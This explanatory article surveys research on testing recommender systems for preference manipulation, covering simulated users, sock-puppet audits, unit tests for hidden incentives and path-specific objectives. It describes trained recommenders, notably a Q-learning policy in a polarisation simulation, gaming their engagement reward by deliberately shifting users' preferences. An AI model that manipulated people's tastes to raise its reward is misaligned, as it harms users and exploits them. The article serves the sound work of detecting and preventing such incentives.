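# Testing recommender systems for preference manipulation with simulated users and sock-puppet accounts

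## What preference manipulation by a recommender is, and what each test can see

A recommender system is software that chooses which of a very large number of videos, posts, articles or products a person will see next. YouTube's suggested videos, TikTok's For You page and Facebook's News Feed all come from recommender systems, whose algorithms the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* calls the engine of these platforms. Most recommenders learn from engagement, meaning responses that a company can observe, such as clicks, likes and watch time. A recommender can raise engagement by serving people's tastes better, or by changing their tastes into ones that are easier to serve. Researchers call this second approach preference manipulation.

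Researchers test for preference manipulation in two main ways. They run recommenders against simulated users, which are programs whose preferences can change, or use automated accounts, called sock puppets, on live platforms and record what the platforms recommend. The two methods measure different things, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about the other.

### How a recommender works

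A recommender's policy is the rule that maps the system's data on a user to the items it shows next. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) writes the recommender as a function. The input is the user's history: the lists of items the user saw, the item they picked from each list, and a rating of their satisfaction with it. The output is a new list of *k* items, called a slate.

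The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, makes a good worked case because the company publishes code for it. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code, a neural network takes in a user's past likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions. The user might like the post, repost it, linger over it or follow its author, or might block the author or report the post. The score is then a weighted sum:

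score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Liking and reposting have positive weights, and blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. After some adjustments, including one that ranks repeated posts by the same author lower, the highest-scoring posts fill the feed.

The user's response to each slate becomes part of the history that the recommender uses to choose the next one. This feedback loop runs at two speeds. Yao and colleagues point out that companies seldom update a model's parameters after every click, but the model's representation of an individual user changes with each interaction. More slowly, engineers retrain the model on logs of behaviour that earlier versions helped to bring about. The logs therefore don't directly show a user's tastes. Yao and colleagues give the example of a food recommender whose users eat badly. The same log could result whether the system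 causes the habit or only reflects it.

Much turns on what the engineers train the policy to maximise. Write r₀ for the engagement that the next recommendation earns, r₁ for the engagement from the one after that, and so on. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay off over time, the usual objective is a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

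Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later engagement counts. When γ is 0, training counts only the next response and produces a myopic policy. When γ is near 1, training also credits a recommendation with the engagement that follows it over many steps, which produces a long-horizon policy. X's formula looks myopic because it adds up probable responses to a single post and has no term for later engagement. But it would still favor long-term engagement if engineers chose the weights by watching which settings keep people coming back for months.

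Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, ranking items by the immediate response they predict, but companies have been moving away from that. *RecoMind* (2025), by Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest, compared a policy of this kind with one that maximises engagement over a whole session. In a live test on a video platform, the session-level policy raised the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports on a reinforcement-learning system that ran for a fifth of users on the short-video feed of the Chinese company Kuaishou in late 2024. It raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which are small percentages, but the feed has a very large number of users. Pinterest has since tried another long-term method on 1.5%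 of its home-feed traffic, as *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports. The horizon differs a good deal between such systems, so anyone judging a claim about "long-horizon" training needs to know how long the horizon is. In RecoMind it ends when the user leaves the app, and few people seem likely to acquire new tastes in one sitting.

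### Where the worry comes from

The best-known statement of the worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Social media algorithms typically aim to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the way to do this is to change what users like, rather than to show them what they already like. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage at length: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The system can more reliably supply items that a predictable user will click. Russell says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so training would favour pushing users towards the extremes.

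Three years later, in the World Economic Forum's filmed interview *What is AI?* (2022), Russell described a chain of content that turns people into somebody else, more susceptible to whatever the platform sends next. This time he qualified the claim, saying that the algorithms have learned to do this "according to the mathematical models that we've built", but that the companies keep private the facts that would settle the matter. The argument does not depend on social media. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues more generally that a machine that serves human preferences may gradually mould them "in directions that make them easier to satisfy", much as culture and propaganda already do.

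*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences may be easier to satisfy than others. A platform may hold more content for some tastes, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. In the paper's model, a user's preferences and each item are lists of numbers, and the value the user gets from an item is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up. Suppose a user's numbers for football and cookery are both 0.3. A pure football video then gives the user a value of 0.3. If a month of football videos raises the football number to 0.9, the same video gives a value of 0.9, and the platform has gained without learning anything new about what the user originally liked.

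A toy case from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, shows what a long horizon adds. Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so the first dose of it counts as −100. It also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and by Bob's new lights each further dose counts as +100. Two steps sum to zero, three to +100, and the total climbs from there. For every horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, and it is best only because the training scores each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step. A myopic policy has just the −100 to go on and leaves Bob alone. (Shortening the horizon is not a full cure, the same paper warns, since it can bring out other incentives to influence people.)

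*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats the problem statistically. If engineers judge a system by how well it predicts clicks, the system can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the second kind of change auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), which is a change in a learning system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. If *x* is the user who turns up and *y* is what that user clicks on, ADS can take two forms.

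Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service, P(*x*). For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. Concept shift is a change in what a given user wants, P(*y*|*x*). For example, exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate to people afterwards, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Krueger and colleagues presume that this makes people more interested in that sort of story later.

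Only concept shift involves a change in individual users' preferences. If moderate users leave, the average user becomes more extreme even though nobody's preferences have changed, and the pooled click data may look much as they would if the service had radicalised people. A test for preference change therefore has to follow the same users over time.

Neither form is bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a car's collision alarm, which prevents the crash it predicts by getting the driver to brake. Preferences can also change for good reasons, and Russell gives the example of reading the *Financial Times*. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and raises concern only about large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system's influence, especially if they leave the person worse off. Drawing the line between acceptable influence and manipulation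 is a separate, hard problem.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a platform manipulates its users' preferences may be making any of four claims:

1. The training setup rewards changing users.
2. The policy changes what users see.
3. The policy changes what users want.
4. The policy changes what users want because doing so pays.

A claim about what training rewards is a claim about incentives, which do not always lead to behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when some behaviour would raise the system's score, *revealed* when a given learner would pick up the behaviour with enough capacity and training, and *pursued* when the learner actually does it. Myopic training can hide an incentive that is present. A revealed incentive may still not be pursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn. *Is there evidence that recommender systems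 are changing* raises roughly this doubt. The post grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes. It suggests that for the algorithms of its day, any gain from changing people would be lost in noise and outweighed by the gain from showing them what they already like. Both this view and Russell's claim that the change was already happening are guesses about magnitudes.

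Exposure is what appears in front of a user. If a feed fills up with football after three clicks on football videos, the user's exposure has changed. A preference shift is a change over time in what the user would choose from the same set of items, so detecting one requires offering the same choice twice. A rise in football clicks is not enough if the feed has also filled up with football. Even when the choice is repeated, a change in what the user picks may have another cause. As the Forum post observes, a user who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on it more from then on, but may only have learned that the channel exists. A click also doesn't show what the user wanted. *Recommended Selves* (2026), which takes up an argument of the economist Amartya Sen, compares the viewer to a smoker. An onlooker who sees someone light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned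 pleasure or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

The strongest of the four claims is user tampering, in which the recommender uses its influence over a user's preferences in order to get more engagement later. A preference shift alone does not establish it. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning policy drove users' preferences to one spot, and a myopic policy, whose training did not reward later gains, did the same to a lesser degree. Similarly, if extreme political content draws clicks today, training will favour it, and would favour it just as much if users' views never changed. To test whether a recommender favours content because shifting preferences raises later engagement, a researcher has to train a second policy on users whose preferences cannot change and see whether it behaves differently. That requires control of the training, which outsiders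 do not have at YouTube or TikTok.

### Simulated users and sock puppets

A simulated user is a program that chooses among recommended items and whose preferences may change in response to them. It needs a choice model, which links its current preferences to the probability of choosing each item, and preference dynamics, the rule for how recommendations change those preferences. Simpler versions leave out the dynamics, such as the "lazy" user who always takes the top item, one of the users Yao and colleagues use to probe recommenders. Because researchers write the user, they can look up its preferences at any step, run it again under another policy, or freeze its preferences and retrain. All four claims can be tested this way, but only for the simulated world, because the designer chose how the preferences change. In the news service that Krueger and colleagues simulate, readers' interest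 in a topic rises whenever the recommender puts an article on it in the top position, so preferences shift "by construction", as they stress. Their experiment can show that one training method produces more shift than another, but not that real readers respond this way. Carroll and colleagues (2022) loosen the assumption by learning the dynamics from records of past behaviour, but they still assume a choice model, and the behaviour they learned from was simulated.

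A sock puppet is an automated account that an auditor runs on a live platform to record what the platform recommends to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) rates the method as closer to an experiment than simply collecting data from a site, because the auditor controls each account's characteristics and behaviour. In one audit the Institute describes, some puppets clicked on *New York Times* articles at random and others on articles that particular Twitter users had shared, and the researchers compared the topics the site then recommended to each. The auditor doesn't have to model the algorithm, because the recommendations come from the real one. Published code is a poor substitute, since the pre-trained model in X's May 2026 release is a miniature with two layers. But puppets are, in the Institute's assessment, at best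 proxies for individual users. They have no preferences to shift, because each clicks by a rule its programmer wrote, and that rule stays the same whatever the platform recommends. The audit therefore measures exposure. It can show that a platform steers an account with a certain history towards more extreme material, but not whether a person with that history would come to want it.

Both methods therefore need evidence from real people. A designer who can choose the preference dynamics can get almost any result from a simulation, so someone has to measure how far and how fast actual preferences move when exposure changes. An auditor has to find out whether real users receive what the puppets received, and whether it affects them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. Experiments on users of live platforms are one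 way to start. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) switched X's feed algorithm on for people who had been reading a chronological feed, and off for people who had been reading the algorithmic one.

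## Checking whether the training setup rewards changing users

The easiest test of a recommender doesn't require realistic users. An engineer puts the training method into a tiny artificial problem where altering the future earns more reward, and sees whether the method learns to do so. Krueger and colleagues published the first tests of this kind, to find out which training methods reveal an incentive that is present but hidden. Engineers often keep incentives hidden, for instance by training only on stored data, but an engineer who doesn't realise this may expose them by accident. If someone changes the learning algorithm to speed up training, for example, this can reveal the incentive, and the system begins to act on it even though the performance measure is the same.

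Even if a large recommender doesn't manipulate anyone, its training may still reward manipulation that is too hard for it to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue the incentive if its training reveals it. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

### The unit tests

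The test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move was, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Despite its name, cooperation is the bad behaviour in this test, because it gives up reward now to put the world into a state that yields more later, much as a recommender might show an unpopular video in order to change the viewer. With a discount factor γ, cooperating gives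 up 1/2 now and adds γ one step later, so it increases the discounted return whenever γ is above 1/2. A myopic learner, with γ at 0, should defect every time. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

Krueger and colleagues first tested a plain reinforcement-learning algorithm with γ set to 0, and it passed. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at a fixed interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still myopic and the reward table was unchanged, but large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the interval was short.

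Part of the explanation is that the copying works on a longer timescale than the learners do. But the failures also appeared when copying happened after every step, and an example with five learners shows how. Suppose all five cooperate and earn 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the copying step overwrites one of the cooperators with a second defector. At the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because its slot has a history of cooperation, while the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both are defecting after a defection and earn −1/2. The three cooperators, which earn 0, are now the best in the population, so copies of them replace the defectors. Cooperators replace defectors without any lookahead, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which puts it in a higher-reward state.

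The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no copying step. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it with γ set to 0 and a random move 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, and in a larger set it failed in 10 of 30 runs. If both previous moves were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. However, a run of defections earns 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, which lowers the estimate for defecting until the learner switches back. The failures occurred only when the learner started with an artificial memory of one bad defection and a first state fixed as cooperative. Without this setup, it always ended up defecting. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee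 myopic behaviour, but Q-learning doesn't seem to depart from it easily.

A companion test covers supervised learning, where a program learns to predict rather than act. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and training penalises the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now but eliminates the other number's expected error at the next step. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training with large populations often failed it.

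Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the state for the next learner, raising a rival's score instead of its own. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

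These tests should cover the whole training pipeline, including whatever process chooses between finished models. A company might train strictly myopic recommenders and then keep the version that retains the most users over a month. Like the copying step in population-based training, that choice selects on a longer horizon than any of the recommenders has, and a test of only the recommender's learning algorithm would miss it.

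### A toy news recommender

The unit tests contain nothing that resembles a user, so Krueger and colleagues ran the same training methods on a simulated news service. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty, which governs how often that type turns up, and a list of interests, which governs what it clicks on. When the recommender puts an article in the top position, two things happen:

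loyalty of that user type rises by 0.03 × its interest in the article's topic

interest of that user type in the topic rises by 0.003

The program then rescales the interests, so a gain for one topic reduces the others. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and every ten steps they replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. For comparison, they ran 20 trials from the same random seeds without copying.

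With copying, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user.

Faster drift doesn't by itself show that the training rewards drift. In this world people become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing each type of user its favourite topic. It will therefore cause more drift than an inaccurate one even if training doesn't reward the drift. To account for this, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training, and above 60% it produced more. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. This comparison is the experiment's best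 evidence that selection favours learners for the drift they cause. But it comes from one invented world, and the pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping did not work here. With population-based training, it made little difference to the drift, and without it, context swapping mostly slowed learning. The copies of the news service start with identical users but become different over time, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next. So a remedy that passes the unit tests can fail in a slightly more complicated environment.

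### From recommendation to preference to reward

A tester can look for an incentive to change users in the structure of the problem, without running a learner and watching it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) does this with a causal influence diagram, a chart with squares for decisions, circles for facts about the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows showing what affects what.

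In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the system uses its record of a user's behaviour to make a recommendation, then receives a new record and a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this diagram omits the user's actual interests, which the system never observes directly. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the user's interests. An arrow runs from this circle to the next record, because interests affect clicks, and another runs to it from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change their interests.

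Write A for the recommendation, θ for the user's preferences, S for the record and R for the reward, with numbers for the time steps. The diagram now contains this path:

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The recommendation changes the user's preferences, the changed preferences affect later clicks, and the clicks bring reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this causal path to define user tampering at two levels. Tampering is *learnable* if such a path exists, because a policy could then gain reward by changing preferences. A trained policy *exploits* tampering if it has learned to use the path, meaning that the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

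An auditor can check on paper whether a policy could learn to tamper with users' preferences. A myopic policy trains only on the reward R₁, which depends on the record S₂, and the changed preferences θ₂ come too late to affect that record. Changed preferences do affect the reward of any long-horizon policy that trains on clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that tampering is almost unavoidably learnable for commercial recommenders built entirely on reinforcement learning. To remove the link between changed preferences and reward, a company would have to stop rewarding observable behaviour, which they think no commercial platform will do, or stop crediting recommendations with later engagement, which would remove the reason for using reinforcement learning. They also considered remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that scores it, but those remedies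 require that the protected variable has no direct effect on what the system observes next. Users' preferences can't meet that condition because they directly affect clicks, which the recommender observes.

The argument seems right, but an arrow in a diagram doesn't show how large the effect is. The path exists even if a recommendation shifts someone's tastes by a thousandth of a percent. Every long-horizon recommender that trains on engagement has this path, so we can't use the diagram to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

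A myopic recommender can also change users harmfully without gaining any reward from the change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model a recommender that can show clickbait, which immediately earns more engagement but makes users trust later recommendations less. A policy with a one-step horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because the loss of trust eventually lowers its reward. They note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues say that a training objective rewards influence whenever every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. Clickbait meets that definition, but it doesn't count as user tampering because the recommender gets its click whether or not the user loses trust afterwards, so a tester who looks only for tampering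 will miss this kind of harm.

### The simulation that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a recommender would learn to increase its reward by changing a user's preferences. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user begins with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two sources. The centrist user begins with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a centrist post and a 0.2 chance for each of the other two.

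Preferences change by a single rule. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average), up to a ceiling of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and the centrist's preferences never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which people who saw a lot of content from the other side often became more polarised. They chose the ceiling themselves, to stop users from clicking on everything they agreed with.

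They trained the recommender by Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, each episode had three phases. For roughly the first quarter, the recommender showed centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, even though these users seldom click on them. In the remaining half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the users by then clicked on more often. With right-wing users the pattern was reversed, and centrist users saw posts roughly in proportion to their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with new types of user that were not included in training.

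Some arithmetic for the strong-left user shows why the detour pays. Showing a right-wing post in place of a left-wing one costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.422, on average, and a gain of 0.022 per post covers the cost after 14 posts. Now suppose the recommender already knows what kind of user this is. It shows *k* right-wing posts and then only left-wing ones. Below the ceiling, its expected number of clicks is

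0.1*k* + (30 − *k*) × 0.4 × 1.055^*k*

With the average factor at every step, this gives:

| Right-wing posts shown first | Chance of a click on each left-wing post afterwards | Expected clicks in 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 14.3 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 0.75 (ceiling) | 12.8 |

Eight detours cost 2.4 clicks and bring in 4.7. Eleven is the best number, and it earns 23% more than leaving the user alone.

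The incentive depends heavily on the size of the effect. If each right-wing post raised the click probability by 2% instead of 5.5%, it would take 38 later posts to recover the clicks lost in a detour, so in an episode of 30 the best policy would be not to change the user's preferences. A longer episode would restore the incentive. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple models in which a user can move from one set of preferences to another and can't return. If average engagement after the change is higher than the best average available without it, changing the user is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

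Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their policy with a crude baseline, which recommends at random for the first ten posts and then uses only the source with the best click rate. The baseline earned about as many clicks. A rough calculation for the strong-left user suggests that this is because the time spent on profiling cancels most of the gain from polarisation. Seven posts split between left-wing and centrist sources, then eight right-wing posts, then fifteen left-wing ones yield about 11.8 clicks, while the baseline yields about 11.7 if it settles on the left-wing source. (The baseline also polarises this user a little by accident, since about a third of its random posts are right-wing.) Kasirzadeh and Evans find the similarity worrying because training settled on the polarising policy every time they repeated it, although a policy not designed to polarise anyone was nearly as good. The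 more hopeful reading is that a platform in this position would lose very little by choosing the safer policy.

### Retraining with the link cut

The three phases look like tampering, but they don't quite establish that the policy exploits it. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, showing this requires comparing the policy with the one the same training produces when recommendations can't change preferences, and they report no such comparison. Some of the right-wing posts might, for example, only help the recommender find out who the user is. The centrist user comes closest to a control, because nothing the recommender shows can change that user, but the centrist also starts out with different tastes.

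The missing experiment would be easy to run:

1. Train the recommender in the original simulation, from several random seeds.
2. Cut the link from recommendation to preference and train again, with the same users, rewards and seeds. In this simulation, that means fixing the multiplying factor at 1.
3. Run both sets of policies on the same users and compare what they recommend at each step.
4. Run each policy in the other one's world and compare the clicks.

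With the link cut, showing the strong-left user eight right-wing posts still loses 2.4 clicks and gains nothing in return, so training should eliminate those posts. If the retrained policy still shows them, they were not tampering. Finding out who the user is helps the policy get clicks with or without the link, so posts that serve this purpose should appear in both cases. Two runs of the same training never agree exactly, so the test uses several seeds, and the difference between the results with and without the link has to be clearly larger than the difference between seeds.

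Fixing the factor at 1 stops preferences from moving at all, so even a recommender that merely follows its users' changing tastes would behave differently under this control. A better control lets preferences move, but not in response to the policy under test. The tester records how each user's preferences develop under a neutral policy, such as random recommendation, and replays that history regardless of what the policy under test recommends. If the policies still differ, the difference is much harder to attribute to a recommender that is only following changing tastes.

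Kasirzadeh and Evans chose simple Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table and, in theory, converges on the best policy. That guarantee holds only if the learner can observe everything that affects what happens next, and here the user's preferences are hidden. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, might have missed the tampering policy and settled on a safe one. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that deep Q-learning is more practical at industrial scale, but their experiment doesn't show whether it would learn the same policy. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication with deep reinforcement learning or a similar test of a recommender built on a language model.

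Simulated users are already available, but two studies that use them measure how much engagement a recommender can get and do not test for tampering. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a language model plans for a reinforcement-learning recommender, which trains on simulated users with clicks as its reward. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a learned model of users supplies the reward, and its responses shift in the expected direction when the experimenters change five-star ratings in a user's history to one-star ratings.

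Testers could adapt simulations like these, but they would need to check that the episodes are long enough. The language-model study stops at 20 interactions, and the long-term simulation in the other study runs for ten. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, polarising the strong-left user would not increase clicks over ten steps, and would add about a third of a click over 20. A learner that behaved well in a short test could still tamper over a longer period. Another difficulty is that a learned user model's responses may change because a longer history gives it more information about the user, even if the simulated user's preferences have stayed the same.

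Ben Ayed and colleagues trained a session-level recommender in a simulated environment before deploying it on a live video platform. They say they want to make it easier to convert existing recommenders to reinforcement learning, because the conversion has been expensive and risky. The published tests for user tampering still use only a table of Q-values and a few simulated users.

### Path-specific objectives

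If a training setup does reward changing users, engineers can try to take the reward away. They could penalise shifts in preference directly, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a different approach, which is to stop giving the recommender credit for such shifts. They regard preferences as a "delicate" part of the world: it is hard to specify which preferences people ought to have, and deliberate manipulation can easily do damage. Ordinary training scores a recommendation *a* by the engagement that follows from it, including engagement that comes from the preferences *Z* it brings about. A path-specific objective replaces those preferences with the ones the user would have had after some default recommendation *d*:

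ordinary score = U(*a*, Z after *a*)

path-specific score = U(*a*, Z after *d*)

The calculation excludes any effect a recommendation has on reward by changing the user's preferences, but still counts all its other effects. If the strong-left user is scored by their starting preferences, a right-wing post is worth 0.1 and a left-wing post 0.4 throughout the episode, so showing right-wing posts to shift the user's preferences never increases the total reward.

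Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in it. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river and take the short way. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them earns no extra reward and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender trained like this could respond to a user whose tastes had changed, but it would have no incentive to cause the change.

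To use the method, an engineer must estimate how preferences would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways: simulate users under a neutral policy, assume a rule for how tastes normally develop, or freeze preferences at their current values. They tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' news service, with 100 random seeds, and applied the path-specific score at the point where population-based training selects which learners to copy. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the simulated neutral policy slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took at most 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, because Farquhar and colleagues see nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. In their runs, context swapping seemed effective at first but ended with more drift than no remedy,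 because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

The drift slowed but did not stop. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because these users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a recommender with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting today might radicalise them, and a recommender with a path-specific objective would then keep showing it.

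Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no causal analysis can separate the changes people welcome from the ones they don't. One author dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would be doing the author a favour, but its causal diagram would look the same as that of a recommender that turned someone into an extremist. They argue that a system must know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, to tell the two apart.

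This objection is only partly fair to Farquhar and colleagues. Their method allows a recommender to change users' tastes but gives it no credit for doing so, even when users welcome the change, so it would have no incentive to help with the mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin propose asking users before changing their tastes, but they admit that a recommender could influence users' meta-preferences before asking.

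Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that scoring recommendations by the preferences people would have had anyway means not helping them improve on those preferences, and may not even prevent influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that scores its actions by his current ambition will push him into poetry, and so change what he wants.

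There is also a practical obstacle, which matters more for anyone using the method on a live platform. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when an effect takes more than one step, no experiment can measure its path-specific part without further assumptions. That part depends on what a user would click on after seeing one item while holding the preferences they would have formed by seeing another. No real user is ever in that position, but a simulated user can be if someone has specified how its preferences respond to what it sees.

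## Building a simulated user whose preferences can change

The simulated users in the incentive tests were crude, but this mattered little because the tests only had to show whether training would reward changing the users. Someone who wants to forecast how a recommender will affect its users has to build the simulated user more carefully, deciding how to describe items and preferences, how the user picks from a slate, how the user's preferences change, and where the parameter values will come from.

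### Describing items and preferences

Most simulators calculate an item's value as in the football example, from one list of numbers for the item and another for the user's preferences. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source Python package that keeps two preference lists for each user. One holds the user's actual preferences, which determine the clicks, and the other holds the recommender's current estimate of them, which determines the slate. Keeping the two separate is important because a recommender that learns more about a user changes its estimate even if the user hasn't changed.

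In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues use lists of two numbers and fix their length at 1, so that every item and every set of preferences is a point on a circle. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. This makes a plot of preferences over time easy to read. But a taste can only change direction, and can't grow stronger in the way the taste for football did when it rose from 0.3 to 0.9. To test whether a recommender makes people keener on what they already like, a tester has to let the lengths vary.

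### Choosing from a slate

The usual choice model is the conditional logit, which Carroll and colleagues also use:

P(item) = e^(β × value of the item) ÷ Σ e^(β × value of each item on the slate)

The number β sets how consistently the user picks the more valuable item. Take a slate with a football video, (1, 0), and a cookery video, (0, 1), and a user whose preferences are (0.8, 0.6). The football video is worth 0.8 to this user and the cookery video 0.6. With β at 1, the chance of choosing football is

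e^0.8 ÷ (e^0.8 + e^0.6) = 2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 1.82) = 0.55

With β at 4, the user has a 0.69 chance of picking football. With β at 0 the chance is 0.5, and with a very large β the user nearly always picks football.

In their simulation, a slate mixes several types of content, so they also multiply each term by that type's share of the slate. If three-quarters of the slate is football and β is 1, the chance of choosing football rises from 55% to 79%, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. A choice model lets the tester subtract this effect of exposure.

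A more consistent user also gets more value from the same slate, averaging 0.74 when β is 4 and 0.71 when β is 1. Carroll and colleagues use this to build in an incentive for manipulation. They vary β around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more reward from users whose preferences lie near those points. This is a simple version of Russell's claim that predictable users are worth more.

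Choices alone may not show which part of the model has changed. Suppose a user picked football 55% of the time last month and 69% of the time this month, from the same balanced slate. The preferences may still be (0.8, 0.6) while β has risen from 1 to 4, or β may still be 1 while the preferences have shifted to about (0.98, 0.18). Clicks on these two videos fit both explanations equally well. Carroll and colleagues think that inferring preferences from behaviour almost requires assuming a choice model. Some methods estimate hidden states and their link to behaviour together, but the standard one requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables, and they don't expect either condition to hold for real people.

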